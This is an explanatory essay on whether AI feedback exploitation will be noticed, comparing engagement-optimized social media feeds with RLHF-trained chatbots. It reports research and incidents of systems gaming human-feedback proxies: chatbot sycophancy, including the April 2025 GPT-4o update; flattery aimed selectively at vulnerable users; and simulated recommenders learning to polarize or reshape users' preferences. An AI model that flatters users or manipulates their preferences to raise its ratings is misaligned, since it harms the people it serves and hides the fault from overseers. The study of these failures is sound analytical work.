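# Social media feeds as a precedent for how soon chatbots' exploitation of human feedback will be noticed

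## How feeds and chatbots learn from human reactions, and the dispute over whether people will notice exploitation

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders the items each person sees in a feed or list of suggestions. Facebook, YouTube and X (formerly Twitter) all use recommender systems, and their engineers train them on engagement, measured by clicks, minutes watched, comments, reactions and return visits. Developers of chatbots such as ChatGPT instead collect people's judgements of a model's answers and train the model to produce answers that people are likely to rate highly, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

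Both methods optimize a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what somebody wants. Facebook cannot observe whether an evening of scrolling did a person any good, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, cannot observe whether an answer helped, but both can record people's reactions. Reactions and benefit often go together. When they don't, a system that keeps getting better at drawing reactions may harm the people who give them.

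Social media feeds have exploited human reactions since at least the early 2010s, and AI safety researchers disagree about what this implies for chatbots. Some find the history reassuring because people disliked what the feeds did, complained, and got changes. Others suspect that companies fixed only the faults people could see. Judging between these views requires knowing how feeds and chatbots learn, and what has to happen before anyone acts on a system's exploitation of its users.

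### How a feed ranks posts

A person who opens Facebook could see any of a thousand or more posts. Lada, Wang and Yan (2021) describe in *How does News Feed predict what you want to see?* how their employer's software narrows and orders these posts in about a second. It gathers every eligible post from the person's friends, groups and pages and checks them for problem content. A lightweight model then cuts them to about 500. Larger neural networks score the remaining posts, and a final step mixes the types of content so that nobody gets one video after another.

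Most of the personalization happens in the scoring. For each post, the models use past behaviour to estimate how likely a particular person is to like it, comment on it, share it and so on. Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, in his Knight First Amendment Institute essay *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023), summarizes this as predicting a person's reaction from how people with similar habits and connections reacted to similar posts.

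The estimates for different actions can point in different directions. Lada and colleagues imagine a user called Juan, who is more likely to "like" a friend's running video than an article about the Milky Way, but more likely to comment on the article. To put the two in order, the software needs an exchange rate between likes and comments. The company supplies one by giving each action a weight, and the score of a post is a weighted sum:

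$$\text{score}(u,i)=\sum_{a} w_a\,P(a\mid u,i)$$

Here $u$ is the user, $i$ is the post, and $a$ runs over the possible actions. $P(a\mid u,i)$ is the predicted probability that the user will take action $a$ on seeing the post, and $w_a$ is the weight of that action. The software adds up the weighted probabilities for each post and sorts the posts from the highest total to the lowest. Platforms differ in the details (YouTube ranks by expected watch time), but Narayanan finds the differences small compared with the similarities.

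X has published an unusual amount about how its feed ranks posts. In the notes to code it updated in May 2026, X (2026) lists fifteen actions that its model predicts, including liking, replying and "dwell" (pausing over a post). Four of the fifteen express displeasure: marking a post "not interested", muting the author, blocking the author and reporting the post. X published the weights it gives to users' actions in August 2026, around the time of Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* (2026). According to Social Media Today, which relayed an analysis by Business Insider, a like then counted for 0.5, a repost for about 1, a reply for about 5 and copying a post's link for about 20. A mute counted for −59 and a report for −234.

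An example with X's weights and invented probabilities shows how the scoring works. Suppose a user has a 10% chance of liking a friend's holiday photo and a 0.5% chance of replying to it. The photo scores 0.10 × 0.5 + 0.005 × 5 = 0.075. The same user has only a 2% chance of liking an insulting political post, but a 4% chance of replying to it and a one in 10,000 chance of reporting it. That post scores 0.01 + 0.20 − 0.023, or about 0.187, which is well above the photo. The formula gives a reply the same weight whether it is friendly or furious. The penalty for a report is large, but the photo would rank higher only if the chance of a report rose to about one in 1,700.

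Machine learning supplies the probabilities, while people choose the weights. When Twitter first released its formula in 2023, it kept the weights in a separate file because staff adjusted them so often, as Narayanan noted in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* He was pleased that the formula did not seem to use dwelling, since optimizing for it would amplify trashy content that people stare at in spite of themselves, but dwelling is on X's list in 2026.

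Companies can also include people's opinions in the calculation. Lada and colleagues report that Facebook surveys users about whether a post was worth their time, and favours the actions that people call meaningful. These answers are stated preferences, meaning what people say they want rather than what their behaviour suggests. Surveys do act as a check, but the company decides how much they count against everything else, and Facebook's choice of weights after 2018 became notorious.

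### How RLHF trains a chatbot

RLHF also learns from human reactions, but in a different way. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) describes two steps. First, developers show many crowdworkers pairs of texts, ask which they prefer, and use the choices to train a reward model. This is a separate neural network that gives any text a score, in effect a guess at how well people would receive it. Second, the developers train the language model by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score.

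The usual way to turn choices into scores assumes that the bigger the gap between two answers' scores, the more reliably people pick the better one. If $r(x,y)$ is the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, then

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}$$

Equal scores make the choice a coin toss, and a gap of 2 means that about 88% of raters prefer the higher-scoring answer. Developers adjust the reward model until the choices that people actually made come out as probable as possible. In the second step they look for a version of the language model, $\pi$, that does well on

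$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

The left-hand term is the average score of the model's answers. The right-hand term is a penalty for drifting from $\pi_0$, the model before this training, and $\beta$ sets how strict the penalty is. Developers include the penalty because the reward model was trained on human judgments of only certain kinds of answer, and its scores become unreliable for answers very different from those. Lambert and colleagues note that training can still over-optimize against the reward model.

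A chatbot's reward model works roughly like a feed's weighted sum, turning past human reactions into one number for the system to increase. But a feed picks among posts that other people wrote, so somebody has to write an insult before the software can promote it, whereas RLHF changes what the model itself writes.

The ratings can come from paid raters, users or other language models, and developers can combine these sources. Paid crowdworkers usually judge answers to other people's questions, following the company's instructions. Users rate answers to their own questions, with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down or by picking one of two drafts. Language models can also compare answers, often against a written set of principles. The source of the ratings affects which errors are rewarded. A paid rater told to check facts may mark down a flattering mistake that the user would have enjoyed. User ratings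 are the most similar to a feed's engagement data, and they were among the signals behind the GPT-4o update that made ChatGPT conspicuously fawning in April 2025.

Outsiders have found reward models hard to examine. In 2023, Lambert and colleagues wrote that finished chatbots often get heavy scrutiny from people inside and outside the company, but that developers had historically neither released their reward models nor evaluated them rigorously. Anyone can now look up how much weight X gives a reply when it ranks posts, but most chatbots have no such public table, because the equivalent of those weights is inside a neural network on the company's own machines.

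### Feedback exploitation and the stages of detection

Feedback exploitation here means that a system, whether or not anyone intends it, raises the feedback it is trained on in ways that do not serve, or that harm, the people who give it. Narayanan gives the example of online advertisements that show earwax or toenail fungus. Very few people click on any advertisement, so if one viewer in a thousand clicks on a disgusting one out of morbid curiosity, the software counts it as a success and has no record of the people who recoiled. Advertisers then learn to supply more of the same. The best-known equivalent in chatbots is sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. If people give higher ratings to answers that agree with them, a reward model will learn that preference and training will pass it on to the chatbot.

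"Noticing" an exploit can refer to several events that can happen years apart, so this section separates detection into five stages. A hypothetical chatbot that has learned to praise every business plan it reads serves as an example.

1. **Noticed.** Somebody, whether a user or an employee, remarks that the praise is suspiciously constant and suspects the system.
2. **Measured.** Somebody puts a number on it, for instance by submitting plans that experts consider hopeless and counting how often the chatbot approves.
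3. **Corrected.** The company changes the system in a way that reduces the behaviour.
4. **Shown by outsiders.** People who do not work for the company demonstrate the behaviour, or the harm it does, with evidence that others can check.
5. **Widely accepted.** People outside the field, including those who make laws and buy the product, take it as established.

An exploit doesn't have to go through these stages in order. A company may correct something that no outsider ever documents, and the public may accept a claim long before anyone has good evidence for it. An exploit's detection lag is the time from its appearance to one of these stages, so the stage needs to be specified. For example, the same exploit can have a lag of one week to noticing and three years to correction.

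Even a company that holds all the data has trouble measuring a feed's effects. The standard tool is the A/B test, in which analysts give randomly chosen users a new version and compare their behaviour with everyone else's. It works well for effects that appear within days. Narayanan points out that it works badly for a user who decides after six months that an app has done nothing for them, because the company will have made many other changes by then and can rarely run a test that long. A/B tests also can't detect harm to a whole society. If a feed damages an election, the comparison group is affected too, so the two groups may look the same.

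### The case against recommender systems, and a concession

Vendrov and Nixon's *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area* (2019) was an early and ambitious attempt to treat feeds as a problem of AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people want. The two wrote it for effective altruists, who try to work out where money and careers do the most good. Vendrov and Nixon argued that companies optimize clicks, time spent and daily users because these are easy to measure and improve, although they correlate only weakly with what users care about. By that they meant what users would want with more information and more time to think, which may be very different from what users choose in the moment.

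They argued mainly that work on recommender systems would be practice for the future. These systems already had billions of users and powerful organizations trying to manipulate them, so a researcher with an idea for making software follow human values could quickly find out whether it worked. They also estimated the direct harm. Facebook, YouTube and Netflix together took up about 2.4 billion hours a day, or 100 million person-years every year, and improving the quality of that time by 1% would be worth a million years of healthy life annually. They gave about a 30% chance that their model of the problem was wrong in a way that dramatically undermined the analysis.

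Their opening paragraph made a stronger claim, that the software was extremely addictive and damaged relationships, cognitive capacity and politics. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, reviewed the claim's four sources in a comment. Two were news articles, one was a paper about what users believe about Facebook's algorithm, and the last was about phones and mental capacity, and could as easily implicate email. Shah was not convinced either way about whether recommender systems were a major problem. One of the two authors replied that they now agreed with him about the evidence. An update of 18 October 2021 calls the evidence tying concrete harms to recommender systems "quite weak and speculative", but adds that the main argument does not much depend on it.

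That last point seems fair, since a feed can optimize a poor proxy whether or not anyone has traced a case of damage to it. Still, by 2021 complaints about feeds were widespread and the public had largely made up its mind, while outside demonstration lagged behind. Two people who had argued at length that feeds were misaligned conceded that they could not point to solid proof of what the misalignment had done. Better evidence has arrived since. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) reports a paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* which found that X's feed put engagement above everything else and gave users more of what they hate. That finding concerns what the feed selects, and establishing how the selection affects people's lives takes further work.

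Another objection came from someone who worked on Netflix's recommender and did not know what "aligned" would mean there. People surely prefer Netflix's suggestions to random ones, this person argued, so the system already serves them in that basic sense. A stricter standard is hard to define because people say they want uplifting documentaries and then watch crime shows, and it is unclear what a service should conclude if it followed their stated preferences and more of them cancelled. The person added that Netflix earns its money from subscriptions and has no financial reason to maximize viewing. Another reader replied that they had been trying to turn off YouTube's recommendations, which kept them on the site longer than they wanted, and proposed as a minimal test that a recommender is aligned if the user is better off because it exists. The exchange shows that the definition of feedback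 exploitation depends heavily on what it means to serve users. Some cases are clear either way, but companies and critics can disagree in good faith about those in between.

Vendrov and Nixon also warned that their own proposal could backfire, since partial success at aligning recommender systems might simply produce worse and harder-to-detect versions of the problem. Three years later, that worry was central to a dispute about chatbots.

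### The 2022 exchange

The dispute arose under *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect on what it means to work*, a 2022 post by the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris. "Takeoff" means the transition from current AI to AI that generally matches or outperforms people. Shlegeris argued that if takeoff is fast, the danger that AI systems might seize control will never look much more obvious than it did in 2022, and people who already worry about it will have to do most of the research themselves. If takeoff is slow, he argued, weaker systems will show many of the same faults first, and companies will assign large numbers of people to fix them. People who already worry about the danger should then look for problems that companies will neglect. On that view, choosing a research project means predicting "what things will be obvious to whom when".

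A comment in the discussion, apparently by Shlegeris, predicted that once the public uses RLHF systems widely, people will find it fairly obvious that the method produces somewhat misaligned systems. It cited the Facebook feed as a precedent. According to the comment, most machine-learning researchers agree that the feed optimizes for clicks in a way people are somewhat unhappy about, and they believe this largely because they have used Facebook. People will spend far more time with moderately clever AI, so they will notice its slight misalignment too, which should make the larger danger easier to believe in. The comment also argued that seeing something happen persuades people who already accepted it in principle. Many people had become more worried about AI over the previous five years after seeing impressive systems, even though they would never have said beforehand that such systems were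 impossible.

Someone who appears to be the alignment researcher John Wentworth replied that this account stops too early. If Facebook releases a feed that chases clicks and users dislike it, the company will switch to another metric to protect its business, as the writer recalled Facebook doing. If the new feed shows people only what they agree with, each user is satisfied with their own feed, so there is less commercial pressure to change it. But users can see that other people are in an echo chamber, so this fault also draws criticism and a response. After enough rounds, the remaining faults are those that nobody notices or traces back to the feed. On this argument, companies have every incentive to keep adjusting until the problems stop being visible, and none to continue afterwards.

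The reply also predicted that the adjustments themselves would create hidden problems. It gave the example of misinformation, where Facebook responded to complaints by promoting official accounts of events. When an official account is wrong, the error is much harder to spot because every respectable source repeats it. Putting most people in one echo chamber also makes the echo chamber less conspicuous. The reply gave no figures, and a reader may well doubt that official sources were wrong often enough to justify the complaint. But the mechanism does not depend on this example. A company that uses complaints to decide what to fix selects for faults that do not generate complaints, so complaints have the same problem as a proxy that clicks had.

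One participant thought the comparison made the case against chatbots look stronger than it is. They argued that "don't do something nearly all humans really dislike" is easier to specify than "make the public square function well", so preventing a catastrophe might be more tractable than repairing social media. This argument is about what engineers can fix and doesn't address how soon they would notice a problem.

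### What each side has to be right about

The two positions conflict less than their tone suggests. The forecast concerns whether people will notice mild exploitation at all, and what they will conclude from it. The reply grants a good deal of noticing and asks what is left once companies have responded. Both could hold at once if chatbots go through an early period of obvious faults, followed by a long one in which the remaining faults are subtle. The forecast that the danger will become obvious needs more than the noticing, however. It needs the following to be true:

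- Exploitation of feedback shows up in ordinary use, so that the people on the receiving end can feel that something is off.
- They, or researchers, connect the feeling with the way the system was trained, and do not put it down to the other users, the news or their own lack of willpower.
- The lesson outlasts the repair. People who watched a company fix a fawning chatbot go on believing that the training method tends to produce such things.

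The reply needs a different set:

- Noticing leads to correction fairly reliably, because visible faults cost companies customers or reputation.
- Some exploits escape both users and critics for a long time, and they are serious enough to matter.
- Fixing visible faults leaves the hidden ones in place or adds to them. If a fix usually removed the underlying cause, repeated fixing would make systems better all round.
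- Companies do not look much beyond complaints. A firm that ran surveys and long experiments and acted on the unwelcome results would find some of the faults that its users missed.

The reply's first premise, that companies fix visible faults once people complain, is optimistic and the easiest to overlook. Companies may often know about a visible fault and leave it alone for years because it makes money or because nobody can agree on a remedy. If so, critics would have more faults to point to than the reply suggests, and users would be worse off than the forecast implies.

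Dates from the history of feeds can directly test most of these premises. They can't directly test the claim that some exploits escape everyone's notice because, as the reply acknowledged, any exploit that somebody could name has already been noticed. The closest available evidence is exploits that people noticed late. If people noticed every known exploit quickly, that counts somewhat against there being many hidden ones, while a few that took many years to notice would make many hidden ones much more plausible.

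## Why the reactions being optimized do not report the harm

A company that logs every click and every minute of viewing can still fail to find an exploit in its own data, because exploitation raises the numbers the company watches. Watch time rises both when a feed keeps people up at night and when it has simply become more interesting, so the staff who read the chart have no reason to suspect anything. Harm can go unnoticed in three ways, none of which requires greed or carelessness. People may do things they would rather not do, an average may hide harm to a small group, and the system may change the people whose reactions determine its score.

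### People act against their own considered wishes

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) opens with a party guest who sits next to a bowl of potato chips and empties it without thinking. A host who concludes that the guest loves chips will refill the bowl, though the guest may be hoping that somebody moves it out of reach. The host is relying on what economists call revealed preference, the idea that people's choices show what they want. This works well enough for some choices, such as eating salad, but Kleinberg and colleagues think that platforms rely on it everywhere. To isolate the problem, they imagine a platform whose only goal is to make its users happy, so any harm in their model comes from misreading people and not from the pursuit of advertising revenue.

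The model divides each user into an impulsive self and a reflective self, and treats the reflective self's judgement as the user's real interest. Items arrive one at a time. With probability $p$, an item hooks the impulsive self, and the user moves on to the next item automatically. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to stay. While the reflective self is interested, each item gives it an average value of $v$, and it stays interested after each one with probability $q$. For every item, the model also subtracts $W$, the value of whatever else the user could have been doing. Kleinberg and colleagues call $p$ "moreishness", after the quality in food that makes people reach for another piece.

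A visit then has two phases. The reflective self stays interested for $1/(1-q)$ items on average and gains $v-W$ from each. After that the user would like to leave, but can do so only when an item fails to hook the impulsive self. This overrun lasts $p/(1-p)$ items on average, and each of them brings no value and costs $W$. Adding the phases together gives

$$\text{engagement}=\frac{1}{1-q}+\frac{p}{1-p}\qquad\qquad \text{welfare}=\frac{v-W}{1-q}-\frac{pW}{1-p}$$

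The overrun is added in one formula and subtracted in the other. The platform can observe only engagement. If a visit would leave the user worse off on balance, the reflective self stays away and engagement drops to zero.

Suppose that $v=3$, $W=1$ and $q=0.5$, and that the platform tries out content of increasing moreishness:

| Moreishness ($p$) | Items per visit | Welfare per visit |
|---|---|---|
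| 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 0 |
| above 0.8 | 0 (the user quits) | 0 |

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, the setting with the most engagement always leaves the user with zero welfare. As long as the user still gets some benefit, a little more moreishness lengthens the visit without driving the user off, so an optimizer keeps increasing it until no benefit is left. Visits triple in length as the benefit falls to zero, and then the user goes "cold turkey".

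Longer visits can also come with higher welfare. If $p$ stays at zero and $q$ rises from a half to two-thirds, the content holds the reflective self's interest for longer, visits grow from two items to three, and welfare grows from 4 to 6. An A/B test that measured the length of visits would show an increase both for this change and for the one that raised $p$ to 0.5 and cut welfare from 4 to 3.

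In practice, the two kinds of change probably come mixed, because content that hooks people is often somewhat more enjoyable too. If $v$ rises from 3 to $3+p$ as moreishness goes up, welfare rises slightly until $p$ is about 0.29, then falls to zero at about 0.85, where engagement is highest. A company on this path could run an honest study early on, find that engagement and happiness rise together, and keep relying on that result after it had stopped being true.

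Optimizing for engagement can also fail users without hooking the impulsive self, because content can hold their interest for longer while giving them less per item, like a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have done. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever engagement and welfare strictly differ on which content is best, the most engaging content is either more moreish or drawn out in this way. Conversely, if nothing on offer is very moreish and everything is about equally valuable, optimizing for engagement does nearly as well as optimizing for welfare. So in their model, how well optimizing for engagement serves users depends on properties of the content that a platform cannot read off its usage logs.

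A platform could look for the harm by asking people after a visit how long they had meant to stay, or by checking whether satisfaction falls as visits get longer. It could also check whether visits are getting longer while fewer people visit. Or it could suggest a break and count how many people leave immediately, since those who do were probably there only out of momentum. But surveys bring in orders of magnitude less data than clicks, and somebody has to suspect a problem before running these checks.

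Kleinberg and colleagues did not estimate $p$ or $q$ for any real platform, so their model shows that engagement can mislead but not how often it does. There is some evidence that what people do on real feeds differs from what they want. For example, *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* found that Twitter users did not prefer the political posts Twitter's ranking picked for them. The model may also be too optimistic, because its users correctly foresee the downsides of a visit and quit once these outweigh the benefit. Real people who underestimate how long they will stay would keep coming back even when visits leave them worse off, and the abrupt departures that might have alerted the company would come later or never.

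Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, extends the model to ask whether users can correct the system themselves. One example is a therapy chatbot whose affirming mode keeps the conversation going with validating answers while delaying real progress. Users can teach the system otherwise by refusing to engage with tempting material, but each refusal gives up something now for better suggestions later. Shirali finds that users who plan far enough ahead can steer the algorithm, while the rest end up serving its objective. A small signal that takes slight effort, such as an extra click to express disinterest, considerably reduces how far ahead users must plan. X's "not interested" button is roughly such a signal, although it helps only people who are reflective enough in the moment to press it.

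### Averages hide minorities

The two-selves model follows one user, whereas companies choose between versions of a product by looking at thousands or millions of users together. Imagine that a company tests a more flattering version of its chatbot and counts the share of answers that get a thumbs-up. Two percent of users are vulnerable, perhaps because they are in the middle of a mental health crisis, and the flattery does them real damage. They also love it, and their approval rate goes from 10% to 30%. Everyone else's goes from 10% to 10.5%. All of these figures are invented. The new average is

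$$0.02\times 30\%+0.98\times 10.5\%=0.60\%+10.29\%=10.89\%$$

The company sees approval rise from 10% to 10.89% and releases the new version. The vulnerable users contributed 0.02 × 20 = 0.40 percentage points of that 0.89-point gain, and everyone else contributed 0.98 × 0.5 = 0.49. About 45% of the apparent improvement therefore came from the 2% of people the new version was harming.

Those few people would have kept the average slightly above 10% even if everyone else's approval of the new version had fallen from 10% to 9.6%. The effect depends on how strongly the vulnerable group reacts. If its approval had risen only to 12%, the group would have supplied less than 8% of the gain.

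Breaking the results down by group would not be enough to reveal the harm. A test with 10,000 people would include about 200 vulnerable ones, and a jump in their approval from 10% to 30% would be too large to mistake for chance. But the analyst would have to know which 200 people to look at, and people do not say they are vulnerable when they sign up. Even with the right list, the analyst would see that the group's approval had tripled, which looks like satisfaction. Recognizing the harm takes information from outside the ratings, for instance from a worried relative or somebody who reads the conversations.

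This counts against the forecast that people will notice misaligned chatbots because they use them all the time. In the example, 98% of users get one extra answer in 200 that they feel like approving, and they could truthfully report that nothing seems wrong. The other 2% are pleased. Neither group has much reason to complain, so a company that relies on complaints will be slow to find the problem. The harm is even harder to notice if the system can tell the two groups apart and limit the harmful behaviour to the people it works on, as language models have learned to do in training experiments. The majority then never encounters the fault, and the average still rises to 10.4%.

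### Russell's claim that feeds change their users

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argued in his book *Human Compatible* (2019) that feeds also change their users. He wrote that an algorithm that maximizes clicks does best by altering users' preferences "so that they become more predictable", because it can then supply items that they are sure to click. In his view, people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable, so the algorithm pushes users towards extremes. Russell listed the resurgence of fascism among the consequences. According to Computing's *Social media*, he repeated the argument in the BBC's Reith Lectures and claimed that these algorithms were already better than any dictator in history at changing what people take in.

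Russell claimed both that feeds change what people want and that they do so because changed people click more. The second claim would make the change a product of the optimization.

zdgroff (2021), in *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, put the obvious question to readers of the Effective Altruism Forum. zdgroff accepted that a sufficiently sophisticated system would behave as Russell described, and doubted that existing ones did. Changing a person is hard. Any gain from making someone a little more predictable would, zdgroff thought, be tiny next to random noise and next to the gain from showing people what they already want to click on.

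A commenter offered a simpler explanation: people click on extreme political content, so a system that maximizes clicks serves it to them. They may well become more extreme as a result, but the system did not need that to happen. Another commenter objected that the algorithm's intentions do not matter if changing users is a good strategy for scoring well in training. The first commenter then asked, without mentioning intentions, whether training would still favour a system that showed a lot of extreme content if that content did nothing to make people more predictable. The commenter guessed that it would, since extreme content gets clicks straight away. Other replies offered stories about cable news, a video about YouTube and radicalization, and a paper on Facebook's notifications. None included a measurement of the effect Russell had described.

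How soon anyone would notice the harm depends on which explanation is right. If the simpler one is right, an outsider can find the harmful material by looking at what the feed shows. If Russell is right, the harm may lie in the order of posts that each look harmless by themselves.

### What the simulations show

A recommender system that ranks posts only by the immediate reaction to each one gets no credit for reactions next month, so its training doesn't reward it for changing people. Reinforcement learning over longer periods also credits a recommendation for later clicks, including clicks it caused by changing the person's mind.

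Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, trace this path with causal diagrams. A recommendation affects the user's opinions, the opinions affect later clicks, and the clicks are the reward. They call manipulation along this path user tampering. Tampering is *learnable* if the system can move a user's opinions and doing so would raise its reward. A system *exploits* tampering if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what it would have recommended after the same training in a world where recommendations did not affect later preferences. This definition is close to the commenter's thought experiment.

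Kasirzadeh and Evans then tested whether a standard learning algorithm would do this. They simulated five users, from "strong left" to "strong right", and every session had 30 recommendations, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The strong-left user, for example, began with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 10% chance of clicking on either of the others. The simulation also included a rule, loosely based on field research, that showing partisans posts from the opposing side makes them more likely to click on posts from their own.

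The algorithm learned to exploit the rule. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session learning what they liked. In the second quarter it showed them mainly right-wing posts, which they rarely clicked on. Someone who saw only that quarter might have thought the feed was balanced. In the second half it showed them left-wing posts, which they had come to like more. It did the reverse with right-wing users. The centrist could not be polarized under the rule and got centrist posts. The algorithm used the same strategy with users it had not been trained on.

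Kasirzadeh and Evans also tried a crude alternative that made random recommendations for the first third of the session and then stuck with whichever source had done best. It earned about as much reward as the manipulative strategy. They find this alarming because training repeatedly produced the manipulative strategy when a mostly harmless one was nearly as good. But the result also lends some support to zdgroff, since polarizing people added little reward even in a simulation built to make it reliably possible. Kasirzadeh and Evans call their set-up highly abstracted, and they built the polarizing effect in as an assumption. The experiment makes it plausible that an algorithm will exploit such an effect where it exists, but does not show how strong the effect is in real people.

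*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), by Carroll, Dragan and colleagues including Russell, models Russell's claim more closely. Its simulated users drift towards tastes that they expect the feed to satisfy, and users with certain tastes choose less randomly, which makes them more profitable. The team compared a short-sighted recommender, a long-horizon one, and a long-horizon one that was penalized for shifting users' tastes away from what they would otherwise have been. They scored the items users picked by the users' tastes at the time, by their initial tastes, and by the tastes they would have developed if the recommendations had been random.

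| Items scored by | Short-sighted | Long-horizon | Long-horizon with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tastes at the time (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Starting tastes | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Tastes under random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon system got 31% more engagement than the short-sighted one, with items that users would have found worthless before the system changed their preferences. The short-sighted system changed people's preferences too, though less. A platform normally records only the top row. As Carroll and colleagues point out, a system could completely overwrite a person's preferences and still seem to perform well, as long as the person stayed engaged.

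The researchers simulated both the algorithms and the people, and chose the set-up so that the long-horizon system would act on its incentive to manipulate. They wrote that the extent of unwanted influence in practice "has yet to be measured". CITRIS, a University of California research institute, nevertheless announced the work as research that "shows how social media algorithms shape preferences".

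The table also raises the question of which tastes to score a system by when it can change people's tastes. Scoring by their starting tastes rewards a system that keeps them from developing new ones, while scoring by their tastes at the time rewards a system that changes them to suit what it offers. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) addresses this problem for any AI system that can influence what people value. It compares eight definitions of alignment and concludes that each one either fails to rule out undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical.

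### Evidence from real feeds

Several studies have looked for such changes in real people. In *Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization*, Liu, Baum and colleagues (2023) built a copy of YouTube's interface, filled it with real videos about gun control and the minimum wage, and tilted the recommendations so that some of the 7,851 participants mainly saw more of whichever side they had just watched. This changed what people watched and for how long, but barely changed their opinions. The result counts against the idea that a few videos turn people into extremists. However, each participant watched at most five videos in one sitting, and Liu and colleagues say that their design doesn't cover long exposure or especially susceptible people. Russell's mechanism and the averages problem would matter most under those conditions.

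A longer experiment did find an effect. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active American users of X to its algorithmic feed or a chronological one for seven weeks in 2023 (4,965 people took part, according to Scimex's *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism*). Switching from the chronological to the algorithmic feed raised engagement and shifted opinions in a conservative direction. People who switched were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans consider important, and 5.5 points more likely to regard the investigations into Trump as unacceptable. Their party identification did not change.

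In the experiment, a real feed changed what people think, which supports a modest version of Russell's first claim. His second claim remains unproven, because the experiment did not test whether users became more predictable or whether X's software gained from changing them. The results fit just as well with the simpler explanation that the feed showed people posts they would react to, and some of those posts persuaded them.

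Rystrøm (2023), in *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?*, analysed Amazon book ratings from 1998 to 2018 with a measure of how hard it is for users to change their preferences. The difficulty grew markedly over the period, as one would expect if recommendations were making people more predictable. But the analysis covers only users who did change their preferences, and so much else about Amazon changed in those twenty years that the trend alone can't establish the cause. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large randomized experiment on a platform that ran a temporary campaign to promote a social good. The recommender system learned from the behaviour the campaign prompted, and engagement stayed higher after the campaign ended. The system turned a temporary change in people's behaviour into a lasting change in what it showed them, although the campaign caused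 the initial change and nobody meant to manipulate anyone.

The X experiment contains a similar loop. When Gauthier and colleagues switched users from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one, the users' opinions did not move back. The University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* explains that people kept following accounts they had picked up under the algorithm. This may be why earlier experiments on Meta's platforms, which switched the algorithm off for people who had used it for years, found no political effects. A company therefore can't necessarily learn how its feed has affected people by turning the algorithm off and watching what they do. In X's records, the accounts people picked up under the algorithm would look like ones they had chosen for themselves.

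## Clickbait and watch time: one exploit that was caught quickly and one that was not

Some exploits show up in a company's own data, and YouTube found one of them within about a year. Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy* (2015) gives the account of Cristos Goodrow, the engineer who took over the site's search and recommendations in early 2011. His team judged its work by the number of views, so it used machine learning to recommend whatever people were likely to click on. Views surged, and at first this felt like a success. Then the team studied what people did after clicking and found many of them moving from video to video without finishing any. Someone looking for footage of a recent fight would click on a picture of a knockout, find a man in his living room talking about the punch, and try another video, while the software counted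 each of these clicks as a success.

Some uploaders had learned to exploit this. A WNYC Studios radio programme reported on the "Reply Girls", who copied the tags of popular videos so that the software would list their own videos alongside, and used cleavage to attract clicks.

On 15 March 2012 YouTube made watch time, the time people spend watching, the main factor in its recommendations. Daily views immediately fell by about 20%. Goodrow felt both proud and panicked until the data showed that as many people as ever were visiting and that they were watching for longer. He also had uncomfortable calls with people who made misleading videos for a living, one of whom could no longer pay the mortgage. In August, YouTube publicly explained in *YouTube Now: Why We Focus on Watch Time* that its software had rewarded videos for attracting clicks rather than for keeping viewers engaged.

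Facebook acted against the same trick two years later. El-Arini and Tang (2014), writing for the company in *News Feed FYI*, explained that posts with teasing headlines got a lot of clicks, which moved them up the feed and crowded out posts from friends. In a survey, however, 80% of the time people preferred headlines that helped them decide before clicking whether to read the article. Facebook started using two signals to find these posts. One was people clicking on a link and coming straight back, since they had probably not found what they wanted. The other was many people clicking on a post but few liking, commenting on or sharing it, though an article could pass this test by making readers angry enough to comment.

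Neither company got rid of clickbait for good. In August 2016 Facebook announced a change very similar to the one from 2014, as Fortune (2016) pointed out. YouTube had a second round of complaints about "You won't believe what happens next!" titles some years after it switched to watch time. Headline writers adapt to whatever the software measures, so each correction works only until they find a new trick.

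### Why clickbait gave itself away

Clickbait was easy to catch because the viewers it fooled realized within seconds and left, and the site recorded them leaving. The same log held both the clicks and the viewing times, so an engineer who was suspicious of a view count could check it. Goodrow told WNYC that it was really users, rather than the algorithm, who were defeating the cleavage thumbnails by not watching the whole video, and YouTube only had to keep track. Outsiders could check for clickbait by clicking on a few videos.

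The correction also suited YouTube. It lost a fifth of its views, but people who watch for longer see more advertisements, so it never had to choose between its users and its revenue. Even so, the fix took about a year and required someone to question a metric that was rising.

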